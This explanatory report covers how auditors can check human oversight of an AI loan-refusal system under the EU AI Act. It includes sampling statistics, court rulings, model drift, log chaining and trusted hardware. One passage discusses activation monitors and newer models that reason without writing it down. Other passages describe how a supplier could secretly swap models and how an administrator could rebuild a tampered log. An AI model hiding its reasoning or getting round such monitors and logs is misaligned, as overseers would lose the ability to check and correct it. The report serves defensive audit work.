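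Next, the auditor traces each claim to a legal duty. The claim about opened files relates to the power to override in Article 14(4)(d) and to the authority that Article 26 requires overseers to have. The claim about misread incomes relates to the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). The auditor should also look for duties that no claim covers. If the bank says nothing about stopping the system, that omission is a finding. A promise stricter than the law, such as two signatures on every refusal, is also worth checking, but breaking it would not necessarily breach the Act.

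The auditor then reads the documents, mainly to find contradictions between them. Suppose the instructions limit each officer to 15 applications an hour, but the rota shows three officers on duty on Fridays, working 7.5 hours each. If 600 applications need review that day, each officer would have to review about 27 an hour. The auditor has found a likely problem without opening a loan file, and knows to include Fridays in the later steps.

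The auditor should interview officers without the manager in the room. The auditor can ask each officer to describe the last recommendation they overrode, what they had noticed and what happened afterwards, then look up that application and compare it with the officer's account. If none of the six officers can remember an override, the system may be very good, or overriding may be pointless.

Officers are likely to work more carefully when an auditor is watching. The auditor should therefore compare the observed reviews with the logs from the previous month. If officers take five minutes per file during the visit but took 50 seconds before it, the observation is poor evidence of how they normally work, though it still helps the auditor find out how long a proper review takes.

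The auditor should draw the sample of decisions from the letters that went out, because the log of reviews would omit any refusal that nobody reviewed. Before sampling, the auditor should compare the number of refusals sent with the number officers confirmed. If the letter software sent 18,750 refusals in six months and officers confirmed only 18,700, the auditor has to explain the difference of 50. This comparison covers every refusal and takes a few minutes, but equal totals could still conceal errors that cancel out. Matching the application numbers on both lists removes that problem.

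The auditor then has someone with lending experience review some of the sampled files without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision. At half an hour each, 20 files take ten hours. If the reviewer reaches a different conclusion on a matter of judgement, the officer has not necessarily failed. Overlooking a fact, such as the income on a payslip, is more serious.

To check the bank's own tests, the auditor should ask for the individual answers and recalculate the hit and false-alarm rates. The pass mark should be dated before the test, and the version tested should match the one in use. The auditor can also repeat part of the test with a few new seeded errors, in case the bank has trained its officers on the old ones.

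Finally, the auditor picks an officer to try to stop the system, on a test copy or at a quiet hour. The auditor watches the letter and payment software as well as the officer's screen. This step comes late because it disrupts work and the earlier interviews may already have shown that nobody knows where the stop button is.

### What 59 clean records support

Suppose the auditor picks 59 refusals at random and finds that an authorised officer opened the file in every case. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of finding no failure in *n* records would be

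(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the refusals had failed, a random sample of 59 would have a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of containing no failures. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 records can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 records the chance is 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit.

A stricter claim needs many more records:

| Failure rate to rule out | Records needed, all without a failure |
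|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A failure rate just under 5% would still affect more than 900 of the 18,750 refusal letters sent in six months. If the auditor finds one failure in the 59 records, the upper limit rises to almost 8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate of 5% needs 93 records. The auditor must choose that number in advance, because adding records only after finding a failure makes the result look better than it is.

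The result applies only to the failure that the auditor looked for. An officer can open a file and still miss a wrong income. The auditor could check for this by re-reading the 59 files, but the sample would be weak evidence. Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong and the officers catch 70% of those errors. Then 1.5% of recommendations are wrong and uncorrected, and a random sample of 59 applications would have about a 41% chance of containing none of them. Measuring what officers catch takes much less work with seeded errors.

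An average can also hide a concentrated problem. If one of six officers opens no more than three-quarters of the files and the others open all of them, the overall failure rate may be only about 4%. To rule out a 5% rate for each officer, the auditor would need 59 clean records from each, or 354 in total. It may be better to keep a random sample of 59 for the overall rate and choose extra files from Fridays, new staff or the week after a model update. The auditor must report the two samples separately, because files chosen for looking suspicious cannot be used to estimate the overall rate.

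### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Some patterns in the records deserve a closer look, although each can have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| An officer confirms 40 refusals within one minute | The officer reviewed them one by one and submitted them together | Check when each file was open before the minute in question |
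| Reviews last nine seconds | The officer had read the file earlier, and reopened it after a phone call | Add up all the times the officer had the file open |
| Thirty refusals have identical reasons | The software offers a menu, or the same reason is true of all thirty | Compare the reason with the documents in a few files |
| Nearly every review lasts exactly four minutes | The software closes idle files after four minutes | Ask the software company, and look at what officers clicked |
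| Two reviewers never disagree | The bank sends only clear cases to a second reviewer | Have both assess difficult files without seeing each other's answer |
| One officer makes almost all the overrides | That officer handles the most complicated applications | Compare officers on similar files |

The auditor can decide what review time is too short by timing several experienced officers on only the most basic check, such as finding the monthly income on a payslip. If none of them can do it in less than 20 seconds, a file that was open for nine seconds in total did not get that check. A longer time does not prove that the officer read the file.

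The signs are more convincing in combination. If an officer enters forty confirmations in one minute, gives the same reason for each and has not opened any of the files beforehand, an innocent explanation is very unlikely. The auditor should still ask the officer before drawing a conclusion, because the manager may have ordered the team to clear the queue. In that case, the finding concerns the manager.

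### Two published lists of checks

Auditors can take some of their questions from *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), which matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them. The paper divides these methods into *controls*, which are checks of processes, documents and safeguards, and *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. It describes the two as complementary, with tests supplying empirical evidence of compliance.

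All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time, assesses whether operators can supervise and intervene, and checks that the organisation has documented its oversight and keeps tamper-evident logs. The other three concern users' consent, preferences and freedom to switch AI functions on or off, which have little to do with whether a loan officer catches errors. For technical robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, including simulated attacks and deliberately caused faults. An assessor could therefore follow the list exactly without ever testing whether operators notice when the software fails.

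Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive. One of its controls, that operators are "able" to supervise, could become a test because it raises an empirical question. An auditor could answer that question from a job description or from the share of errors planted on purpose that the operators catch.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) give far more detail in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. With staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for companies that build recruitment software on another company's model. Forty of the questions come under Article 14. They cover, for example, who is responsible for oversight, how the stop procedure works, and what happens to applications the system had already processed when it stopped. This last question is well worth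 asking about the loan system too.

Most of the 40 questions ask whether a measure exists or how the provider designed it. One asks how often monitoring happens and how this ensures that overseers detect problems promptly and accurately, which comes close to asking about effectiveness. Two of the clearest questions about effectiveness are under Article 13, on transparency. They ask how the provider verifies that deployers interpret the output correctly and how it tests whether people can understand the system. None of the questions under Article 14 asks what share of wrong outputs the overseers catch.

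An auditor can add the missing half to many of the published items:

| Published item | Evidence that the measure exists | Evidence that it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override (Buscemi and colleagues) | The button works | Officers use it on wrong recommendations, and the applicant's letter changes |
| Supervisory control (Buscemi and colleagues) | Someone has the role and the access it needs | The hit and false-alarm rates in a realistic test |
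| Interface designed to reduce automation bias (Punzi and colleagues) | A description of the design | Officers miss fewer errors than with the old screen |
| Overseers aware of the risks of automation bias (Punzi and colleagues) | Attendance at a course | Officers find as many errors with a wrong recommendation on the screen as without one |
| Correct interpretation of the output (Punzi and colleagues) | A page in the instructions | Officers explain real scores correctly when asked |

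Auditors still need evidence that oversight measures are in place, because there is no point in testing how well officers use an override button that does not work. Punzi and colleagues intend their questions to prompt reflection as well as collect evidence, and they leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work. Neither list has been shown to distinguish good oversight from bad.

### What courts and regulators have accepted as human involvement

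Courts have more experience with claims of human involvement under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects for them. A company that says a person made the decision can therefore expect a court to ask what that person did.

Europe's data-protection authorities say in joint guidance that human involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, quote the part that helps companies most, which is that a decision is not based solely on automated processing if someone reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. At the bank, an officer who calls the employer about an applicant's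 new contract clearly takes other factors into account, while one who only checks that the score is below 50 does not.

#### Uber's reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers, accusing them of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact with Uber about it, and lost a significant part of their income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the drivers replied that no meaningful human intervention had taken place, and Uber had told them that its decision was final.

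In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that staff had been involved in Uber's deactivations. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that there was a human in the loop and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. Uber had described a review team but had not made clear its members' qualifications and knowledge. The court also held that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

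Uber's problem was a lack of proof. A company that makes this argument in court needs to show who reviewed the case, what they knew, what they looked at besides the system's output, and whether they could have decided otherwise. For the loan refusal of 14 March, the bare log would show none of this. The fuller record would be better evidence, but it would also show that the officer had overlooked the payslip.

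In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not given two of the drivers the explanation that the Court of Appeal had ordered. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, the court set penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber faces a new collective action over how it sets drivers' pay and assigns rides. Rechtspraak's court document *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* summarises the claimants' allegation that the system makes these decisions without human intervention, on which the court has yet to rule.

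#### When the score is already the decision

In the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. But according to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The lender's separate decision was therefore not enough to keep the score outside Article 22.

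This test concerns how much the final decision depends on the score, so even careful and accurate review may not satisfy it. Suppose officers confirm 18,740 of 18,750 recommended refusals. Even if they read every file and found the system nearly always right, the bank would have trouble arguing that it does not draw strongly on the score. Its best evidence would be files in which officers weighed facts the system did not have, including files where they agreed with its recommendation.

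If Article 22 applies, the bank can still use the system under one of the law's exceptions, such as when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. It must then offer applicants safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. An auditor should therefore also sample applicants' complaints and check whether the person who handled each one reassessed the application or only repeated the first officer's answer.

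## What the party that runs the model can and cannot record

No single company can tell an auditor both why the system recommended refusing application 2051 and whether an officer could have prevented the refusal. The bank knows who confirmed the refusal and when it sent the letter. The software company knows what its system sent to the language model, but only the model supplier knows for certain which model produced the output. The *inference path* is everything between a request and the model's output, including the prompt, the model version, the serving software and the hardware. Whoever controls it can record facts that the other companies have to take on trust.

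### One refusal along the inference path

| Step | Fact that arises | Who can record it directly |
|---|---|---|
| The software company's system reads the payslip and writes the request | Full prompt | Software company |
| The system sends the request | Model requested, and chosen settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the answer | Software company |
| The supplier's servers receive it | Model that ran, default settings, safety filters | Model supplier |
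| The model works out an answer | *Activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes | Model supplier |
| The model asks for a credit-register entry | Tool call and the register's reply | Software company |
| The answer arrives at 10:37:52 | Output and time | Software company and model supplier |
| Officer 4 opens the file at 10:38:12 | What was on the screen | Bank |
| Officer 4 confirms the refusal at 10:42:05 | Decision, and the officer's authority to make it | Bank |
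| The letter leaves at 11:00 | Effect on the applicant | Bank |

The bank needs the full prompt to tell who has to fix the misread income, because the applicant would have received the same letter whichever system made the error. If the prompt already gave the monthly income as €240, the software company's document reader dropped the zero. If it gave €2,400, the model made the mistake.

### Four ways to run the model

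The software company in the example calls a model that another company hosts, but it could train and host its own. The bank could run the system on its own servers with an *open-weight* model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights (the numbers that training produced). Or the bank could subscribe to a closed service, in which one company runs the model, the software and the screen that officers log in to through a browser.

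| Audit question | Provider hosts its own model | Provider calls another company's model | Bank runs open weights | Bank uses a closed hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the full prompt? | Provider | Provider, except for anything the supplier adds | Bank | Service company |
| Which model ran, and with which settings? | Provider | Supplier | Bank | Service company |
| Which tools did the model use? | Provider | Provider | Bank | Service company |
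| What were the activations? | Provider | Supplier | Bank | Service company |
| What was on the officer's screen? | Bank | Bank | Bank | Service company |
| Did the officer have the time and authority to override? | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| What did the applicant receive? | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank, or the service company if it sends the letters |

The company that holds the answers to the first four questions varies, while the answers about the officer and the applicant are mostly held by the bank. A bank that runs an open-weight model can answer all seven questions, but only if it employs people who can operate a language model and has set up the recording beforehand.

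*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real arrangements as far more complex and changeable than the roles in the AI Act. For instance, if the software company rented an open-weight model from a hosting firm, the host would know which version ran, the model's developer would know how it was trained, and the bank might have a contract with neither.

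### What control of the path adds

A company that controls the path can make recording a condition of running the model. All requests pass through a *gateway*, the software at the entrance to the path, which can reject any request it cannot log. The auditor then has much better reason to believe the log is complete than if each program kept its own records and some occasionally failed to do so.

This matters most for agents, which take many actions per task. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), Sirkkavaara argues that for every consequential action an agent attempts, software should permit it, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool for this purpose. The paper also recommends showing the overseer how uncertain each risk score is. A risk of 0.4 that could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 calls for more caution than one between 0.35 and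 0.45.

Control over the model also determines how reliably a party can record which model ran. A bank that holds the weights can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. A software company that calls a hosted model gets only a name that the supplier chose and attached to the answer.

With the same weights, prompt and settings, an auditor can *replay* a decision. For application 2051, the auditor could change the income in the prompt from €240 to €2,400 and rerun it. If the system now recommends granting the loan, the misread income probably caused the refusal. The auditor could not learn this from any log, because logs record only what happened.

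A *release gate* holds an output until a person acts on it. At the bank, the gate would block every refusal letter until an authorised officer had confirmed the refusal. If no letter can leave by any other route, the gate's log shows that each letter followed a confirmation from an officer's account. An auditor can check the gate by trying to send a letter without a confirmation.

Of these four advantages, the gate is the most useful for proving human oversight, and it does not require control of the model. The model supplier could not build it, because the supplier loses track of the output once the software company receives it. The gate has to sit just before the output takes effect, in this case in the bank's letter software. It records only a click, so an officer could confirm 40 refusals in one minute and pass through the gate correctly each time.

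### The limits of replay

Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an approval the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but some can remain. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences that result can change a word.

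A single replay that ends in a grant therefore does not prove that the log of the refusal is false, so the auditor should repeat the request. If 20 replays all end in a refusal, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model recommends refusal at least 86% of the time. If 11 end in a refusal and 9 in a grant, the applicant has good reason to complain about the system, whatever the officer did.

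A replay also needs the information that the tools returned in March. If the system queries the credit register again in October, it will get October's debts, so the company has to save each tool's reply along with the prompt.

Above all, the auditor needs the same model, but a hosted model may no longer exist when the applicant complains on 6 October, almost seven months after the refusal.

### How soon an audit of a hosted model expires

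Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of a hosted model stays accurate. Facchini gave models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic a start-up's pitch and prompted them to decide whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Each run presented 216 founder profiles to one model 25 times each, producing 5,400 decisions. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026 and six again five weeks later, for a total of 16 runs of the same pitch over 13 months. The last round also included five other pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 requests.

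In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money than those from less famous universities. The preference also appeared for most of the other pitches. An auditor who reported in 2025 that such models favour elite graduates would still have been right in 2026.

Google and Mistral retired their audited models, and Together AI withdrew DeepSeek's model from the hosting service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and its preferences had changed. The average advantage for elite graduates had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a preference for founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared. The prompts were identical, character for character, so they cannot explain the change.

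The evidence for that change is moderate. A joint test of nine effects found a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005), but none of the nine passed the strictest test individually. In 2025, Facchini also did not record which model the supplier said had answered. The records of the later runs include this, and the reported name always matched the requested one.

#### Redirected names and short notice

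A supplier can change a hosted model in two ways. In what Facchini calls *version drift*, the model stays the same but the supplier alters how it runs, for instance with a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the supplier retires the model or reassigns its name to a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. If the bank had tested its officers in September with a system built on the older model, it would have been using a different system by mid-October.

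Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise for generally available models with the notice they gave.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 three months ahead |
| Mistral | Six months | Announced the retirement of the audited model three months ahead |
| Google | None for stable versions | Announced the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash three and a half months ahead |
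| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Removed DeepSeek's model in May 2026; only the removal date is on record |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Its audited model remains in service |

In both cases where Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given, the supplier gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. The companies make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time, and none of the public contracts guarantees a stable model. Facchini was the only person to code these documents, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

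#### What expires at the bank

Facchini's theory of *evidence anchoring* holds that how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the measured property is shared by a class of models or specific to one, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite graduates is shared by the whole class, so that finding still holds after a model is replaced, but the size of the preference is specific to one model, so the figure goes out of date when the supplier changes that model. An organisation that runs open weights itself decides when the model changes, and therefore when its audit goes out of date.

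The same reasoning applies to tests of overseers. The officers' tendency to follow a recommendation is a habit, so it will probably persist after a model update. Their 70% hit rate may change, so the bank plans to retest them after each update. It can do this only if someone tells it about the update.

A bias can also shift from an outcome that is measured to one that isn't. Among the founders whom DeepSeek's older model funded, elite graduates received €30,435 more than others. With its successor, this gap shrank to €9,403, which an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported as an improvement, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

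Facchini recommends using fixed model versions, recording which model answered each request, and auditing again after any notice of retirement or redirection. These measures help, but they would miss some changes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite graduates noticeably more in October than in September, although its reported name had not changed. With only two runs, Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed or the difference was noise. The software company could reduce this uncertainty by sending the same hundred old applications to the model every week to learn how much its answers normally vary.

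### Evidence from inside the model

Whoever holds the weights can also inspect the activations. These might show whether a refusal depended on income, the reason given in writing, or on something like the applicant's nationality. Keeping them for every application takes a lot of storage. In a model with 80 layers that each produce 8,000 numbers per word fragment, a prompt of 5,000 fragments creates 6.4 gigabytes of activations at two bytes per number. At 600 applications a day, that is almost 4 terabytes daily. A company can instead recompute them later, as long as it still has the weights and the prompt.

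More internal information does not automatically make an audit better. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, using ten versions of the evidence but the same passages and instructions. In some versions, the model received only notes and quotations from the passage. In others, it received internal evidence, with or without the notes and quotations. This included readable labels for patterns in the activations of a second model that had processed the passage. As a control, some reports used internal evidence from the wrong case. Human reviewers scored reports from four of the versions on a scale of 1 to 5, covering all 60 passages in each.

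| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal evidence cited about ten pieces of evidence each, and reports with evidence from the wrong case cited nearly as many. Reports with notes and quotations cited about four. Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case, 39 were largely correct about the passage but misused the evidence badly, which a reader who judged them by their conclusions would not have noticed. Only three of those 39 warned that their evidence was weak.

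Combining both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports, although these had about seven times as many items to draw on as the reports with notes and quotations alone. Both models were small, and no human auditor wrote a report, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a trained auditor would do. Still, Yoo's control is easy to copy. Before relying on activation evidence about application 2051, an auditor could ask a colleague to swap in the evidence from another application. If the auditor's explanation sounds equally convincing with the swapped evidence, the original evidence has added nothing.

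#### Monitors that read activations

Software can also check a model's activations while it runs and raise an alarm. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that improving, testing and deploying such monitors has become more urgent because newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A loan officer who reads a newer model's written explanation may therefore learn less about how it reached its recommendation.

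A monitor's alarm gives an auditor reason to examine a case, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The auditor would need to know the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates on loan applications before giving it more weight. Only the model supplier can run such a monitor under the bank's current arrangement, so the bank would have to trust an alarm it could not check.

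### What happens after the output

The inference path for application 2051 ends at 10:37:52, before officer 4 opened the file. By Janssen's criterion, even a perfect recording of the path therefore cannot show whether anyone was able to intervene.

A company that runs the officers' screen as well as the model can also record which documents the officer opened and for how long. It still does not know whether the officer could reverse the refusal without a reprimand, had 112 other files to finish, or had learned about the system's known weaknesses. The bank knows some of this and can find out more by asking and testing its staff.

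Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that ordinary logs can contain every call an agent made and still not show on whose authority it acted. They propose attaching the original instruction and the chain of permissions to each action. For a loan agent, the payment entry would then include the number of officer 4's approval. This would help an auditor, but they report no test results, and the approval number would be only as reliable as the bank's own list of who may approve what.

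In a reply to Sirkkavaara, a forum member named Wehrung objects that records of an agent's actions can distract from the decision to let it take them. If an agent can read, export and delete customer data, an auditor should first ask why someone granted all three permissions together. Sirkkavaara answers that an auditor cannot check the stated reasons without a record of how the agent used the permissions. Both are right. At the bank, an auditor would find the permissions in the bank's decisions and contracts, and the agent's actions in the software company's logs.

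A company that runs the model and also employs the overseers can hold both kinds of evidence. Anthropic is in this position with the AI agents that work on its own systems. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how well it oversees them, and the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Outsiders still have reason to want such a check, because the company is collecting evidence about its own oversight.

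Most banks will have to combine records from several companies. This works only if the records share an identifier, such as the application number, and the clocks agree. If the supplier's clock ran 30 seconds fast, its log would date the output to 10:38:22, and officer 4 would appear to have opened the file for review ten seconds before the output existed.

### Whose logs they are

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep only the logs they control, so the amount each must keep depends on how the system is run. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself controls nearly all the logs and must keep them. If it also built the system, it is the provider and must keep them under Article 19 as part of its financial-services records, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. A bank that uses a closed service may control almost none.

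In the loan example, neither the software company nor the bank controls the supplier's record of which model ran, so neither breaks the log-keeping rule by not having it. The rule does not bind the supplier in that role either. The only record that could settle which model assessed the applicant may therefore be one that nobody has to keep.

This gives companies a bad incentive to control less, because they then have less to store. Other duties limit this incentive. The provider must still design a system that can log relevant events, and must monitor that system after selling it, which is difficult without knowing when the model changes. A company also arguably controls logs it has a contractual right to obtain. The Act does not define "control", so it is safer for a company to treat such logs as its responsibility.

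#### Filling the gaps by contract

Article 25(4) requires the written agreement between a provider and its model supplier to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Every supplier in Facchini's later runs returned a model name with each answer, so a supplier could hardly argue that doing so is beyond the state of the art. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, lists retraining among the things suppliers contribute. This supports the view that a provider also needs to be told about retraining, although the Act sets no notice period.

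According to the text on Eduverse, the rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule therefore also requires the developer of an open-weight model to have a written agreement with each provider. People who download a model rarely negotiate, so in practice the licence and documentation would probably have to take the place of that agreement.

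The agreement between the software company and the supplier should cover at least these points:

| Clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Every answer carries the exact model version, and the supplier does not redirect requests without consent | The system changes under an unchanged name |
| Notice of new filters and default settings as well as new models | Version drift |
| A fixed notice period, with compensation if the supplier cuts it short | No time to retest the officers |
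| Access to retired versions for replay while complaints are still possible | The model is gone when the applicant complains |
| Automatic delivery of the supplier's request logs, with shared identifiers | Nobody can match the records |
| Error rates for any monitor whose alarms the supplier passes on | Alarms that nobody can interpret |

The bank is not a party to this agreement, so it needs similar promises in its own contract with the software company. The software company needs the bank to report overrides and missed errors, because it cannot see them itself. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues for this kind of sharing. It accepts that one company should be mainly responsible before a system goes on sale, but says rigid roles are counterproductive afterwards, when unforeseen harms are likely and responsibility is more spread out.

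A small software company may not get these terms from a large supplier. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which the company could at least cite in negotiations. If the supplier still refuses, the company can record its own prompts, settings and answers, and run its weekly test applications. It can also choose an open-weight model for the parts of the system where replay matters most.

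The software company cannot get a log that the supplier never made or has already deleted, even with a good contract. It should therefore receive copies every day instead of relying on a right to request them after a complaint. Those copies would be under its control, and it would have to keep them.

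## Making oversight records that outsiders can trust

Each company in the loan example would benefit from a different record of application 2051. The income in the prompt would show whether the software company or the model supplier made the mistake, so the software company would benefit if its log said €2,400, and the model supplier if the figure were €240. If no officer had reviewed the file, the bank would benefit from adding a confirmation afterwards. Each company also writes and stores the log that could count against it. When the applicant complains in October, an auditor needs a way to check, without trusting those companies, that nobody has changed the entries of 14 March.

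### Chaining the entries

An ordinary log is a file or database table. Access rights can stop loan officers and AI agents from editing it, but an administrator can usually change a recorded €240 to €2,400 without leaving a trace.

A *hash function* computes the same kind of short fingerprint for a log entry as for a file of model weights. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, writes this as

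ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ∥ evⱼ)

where H is the hash function, evⱼ is entry number j, ∥ joins two texts, and ℓ₀ is a row of zeros.

Suppose a manager at the bank wants to hide who confirmed the refusal, and changes "officer 4" to "officer 2" in October. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters, while real ones commonly have 64.

| Entry | Fingerprint in March | Fingerprint after the change |
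|---|---|---|
| 10:37:52, system recommends refusal | 5b2e | 5b2e |
| 10:42:05, officer 4 confirms refusal | 91c7 | d04a |
| 11:00:00, letter sent | e63f | 28b9 |

If the manager changes only the text of the second entry, an auditor who recomputes its fingerprint gets d04a instead of the 91c7 in the log, and knows that someone has altered the entry. To hide the change, the manager has to recompute the second fingerprint and all later ones, which takes a computer very little time. The new chain then passes every check, unless someone outside the manager's reach has kept the old final fingerprint, e63f. The manager could also delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain without it.

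Chaining records takes little computing time. Kao's prototype needed about 28 microseconds on an ordinary server to chain each record and sign it with a secret key. If the bank logged ten entries for each of its 600 daily applications, the computation would take less than a fifth of a second a day. The signature stops outsiders from forging entries, but the company that holds the key can still forge them.

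### Giving the fingerprint to a witness

The bank can prevent such rebuilding by regularly sending a fingerprint of its log to a *witness*, an outside organisation that signs and dates it. A *hash tree* lets one fingerprint cover thousands of entries. Software fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the *root*, is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the bank shows the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. For a day with 6,000 entries, the bank shows 13 fingerprints, and the auditor sees no other applicant's data.

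Once the witness has signed the root, the bank cannot change an entry without changing the root. It also cannot show one version of the log to the supervisor and another to a court if both compare it with the witness's copy. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* recommends requiring signatures from a minimum number of witnesses in a fixed group. If two out of three must sign, at least one witness would have to sign both versions, so the bank would have to corrupt a witness.

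Witnessed logs are an established technique. They grew out of Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general design, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has since published as one of its internet specifications. The software engineer Valsorda describes compatible tools and public infrastructure that anyone can build on.

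But a witness does not read the entries, so it cannot keep false ones out.

### Proving what the machine ran

A model supplier could secretly serve a smaller model, log the larger model's name, chain the entry and have the root witnessed. Chaining and witnessing make later changes to the entry detectable, but they don't show whether it was true when logged. To detect the substitution, the auditor needs evidence from the computation itself.

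One source of records that outsiders can trust is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It can provide an *attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it loaded. An outsider can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. If that software also checks the model's weights and writes the log, the supplier cannot simply invent an entry about which model ran.

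Running AI models with confidential computing has become practical. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without protection on one server. Protection reduced throughput by 1–3% when well configured and by 30–40% with standard software. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they did not test whether the protection resists attack. *EnclaveX* (2026) finds that the overhead is high when a server handles few requests at once and falls as the load grows. A bank with 600 applications a day would often have high overhead, but at that volume it could tolerate the delay.

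The hardware has also improved quickly. When *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) appeared, Nvidia's H100 was the only protected AI processor in wide use, and neither its memory nor its links to other processors were encrypted. The newer processors that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypt those links.

Physical access is the main weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone inserts a device between a memory module and its slot to extract secrets. Such attacks are harder in a guarded data centre, but in an audit, the people with access to the machine may work for the company being audited. Attestation is therefore more convincing if an independent cloud company houses the machine than if the audited company does.

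According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), attestation proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct. The approved software could still wrongly change €2,400 to €240.

#### Proof without trusting the chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced an output from a particular input, without revealing the model. It would expose a swapped model even if the supplier had tampered with its own hardware, and the auditor does not need to trust a chip manufacturer. Checking a proof typically takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites close to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model that writes text needs a new pass for each word fragment, and *DiFR* (2025) gives an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 fragments.

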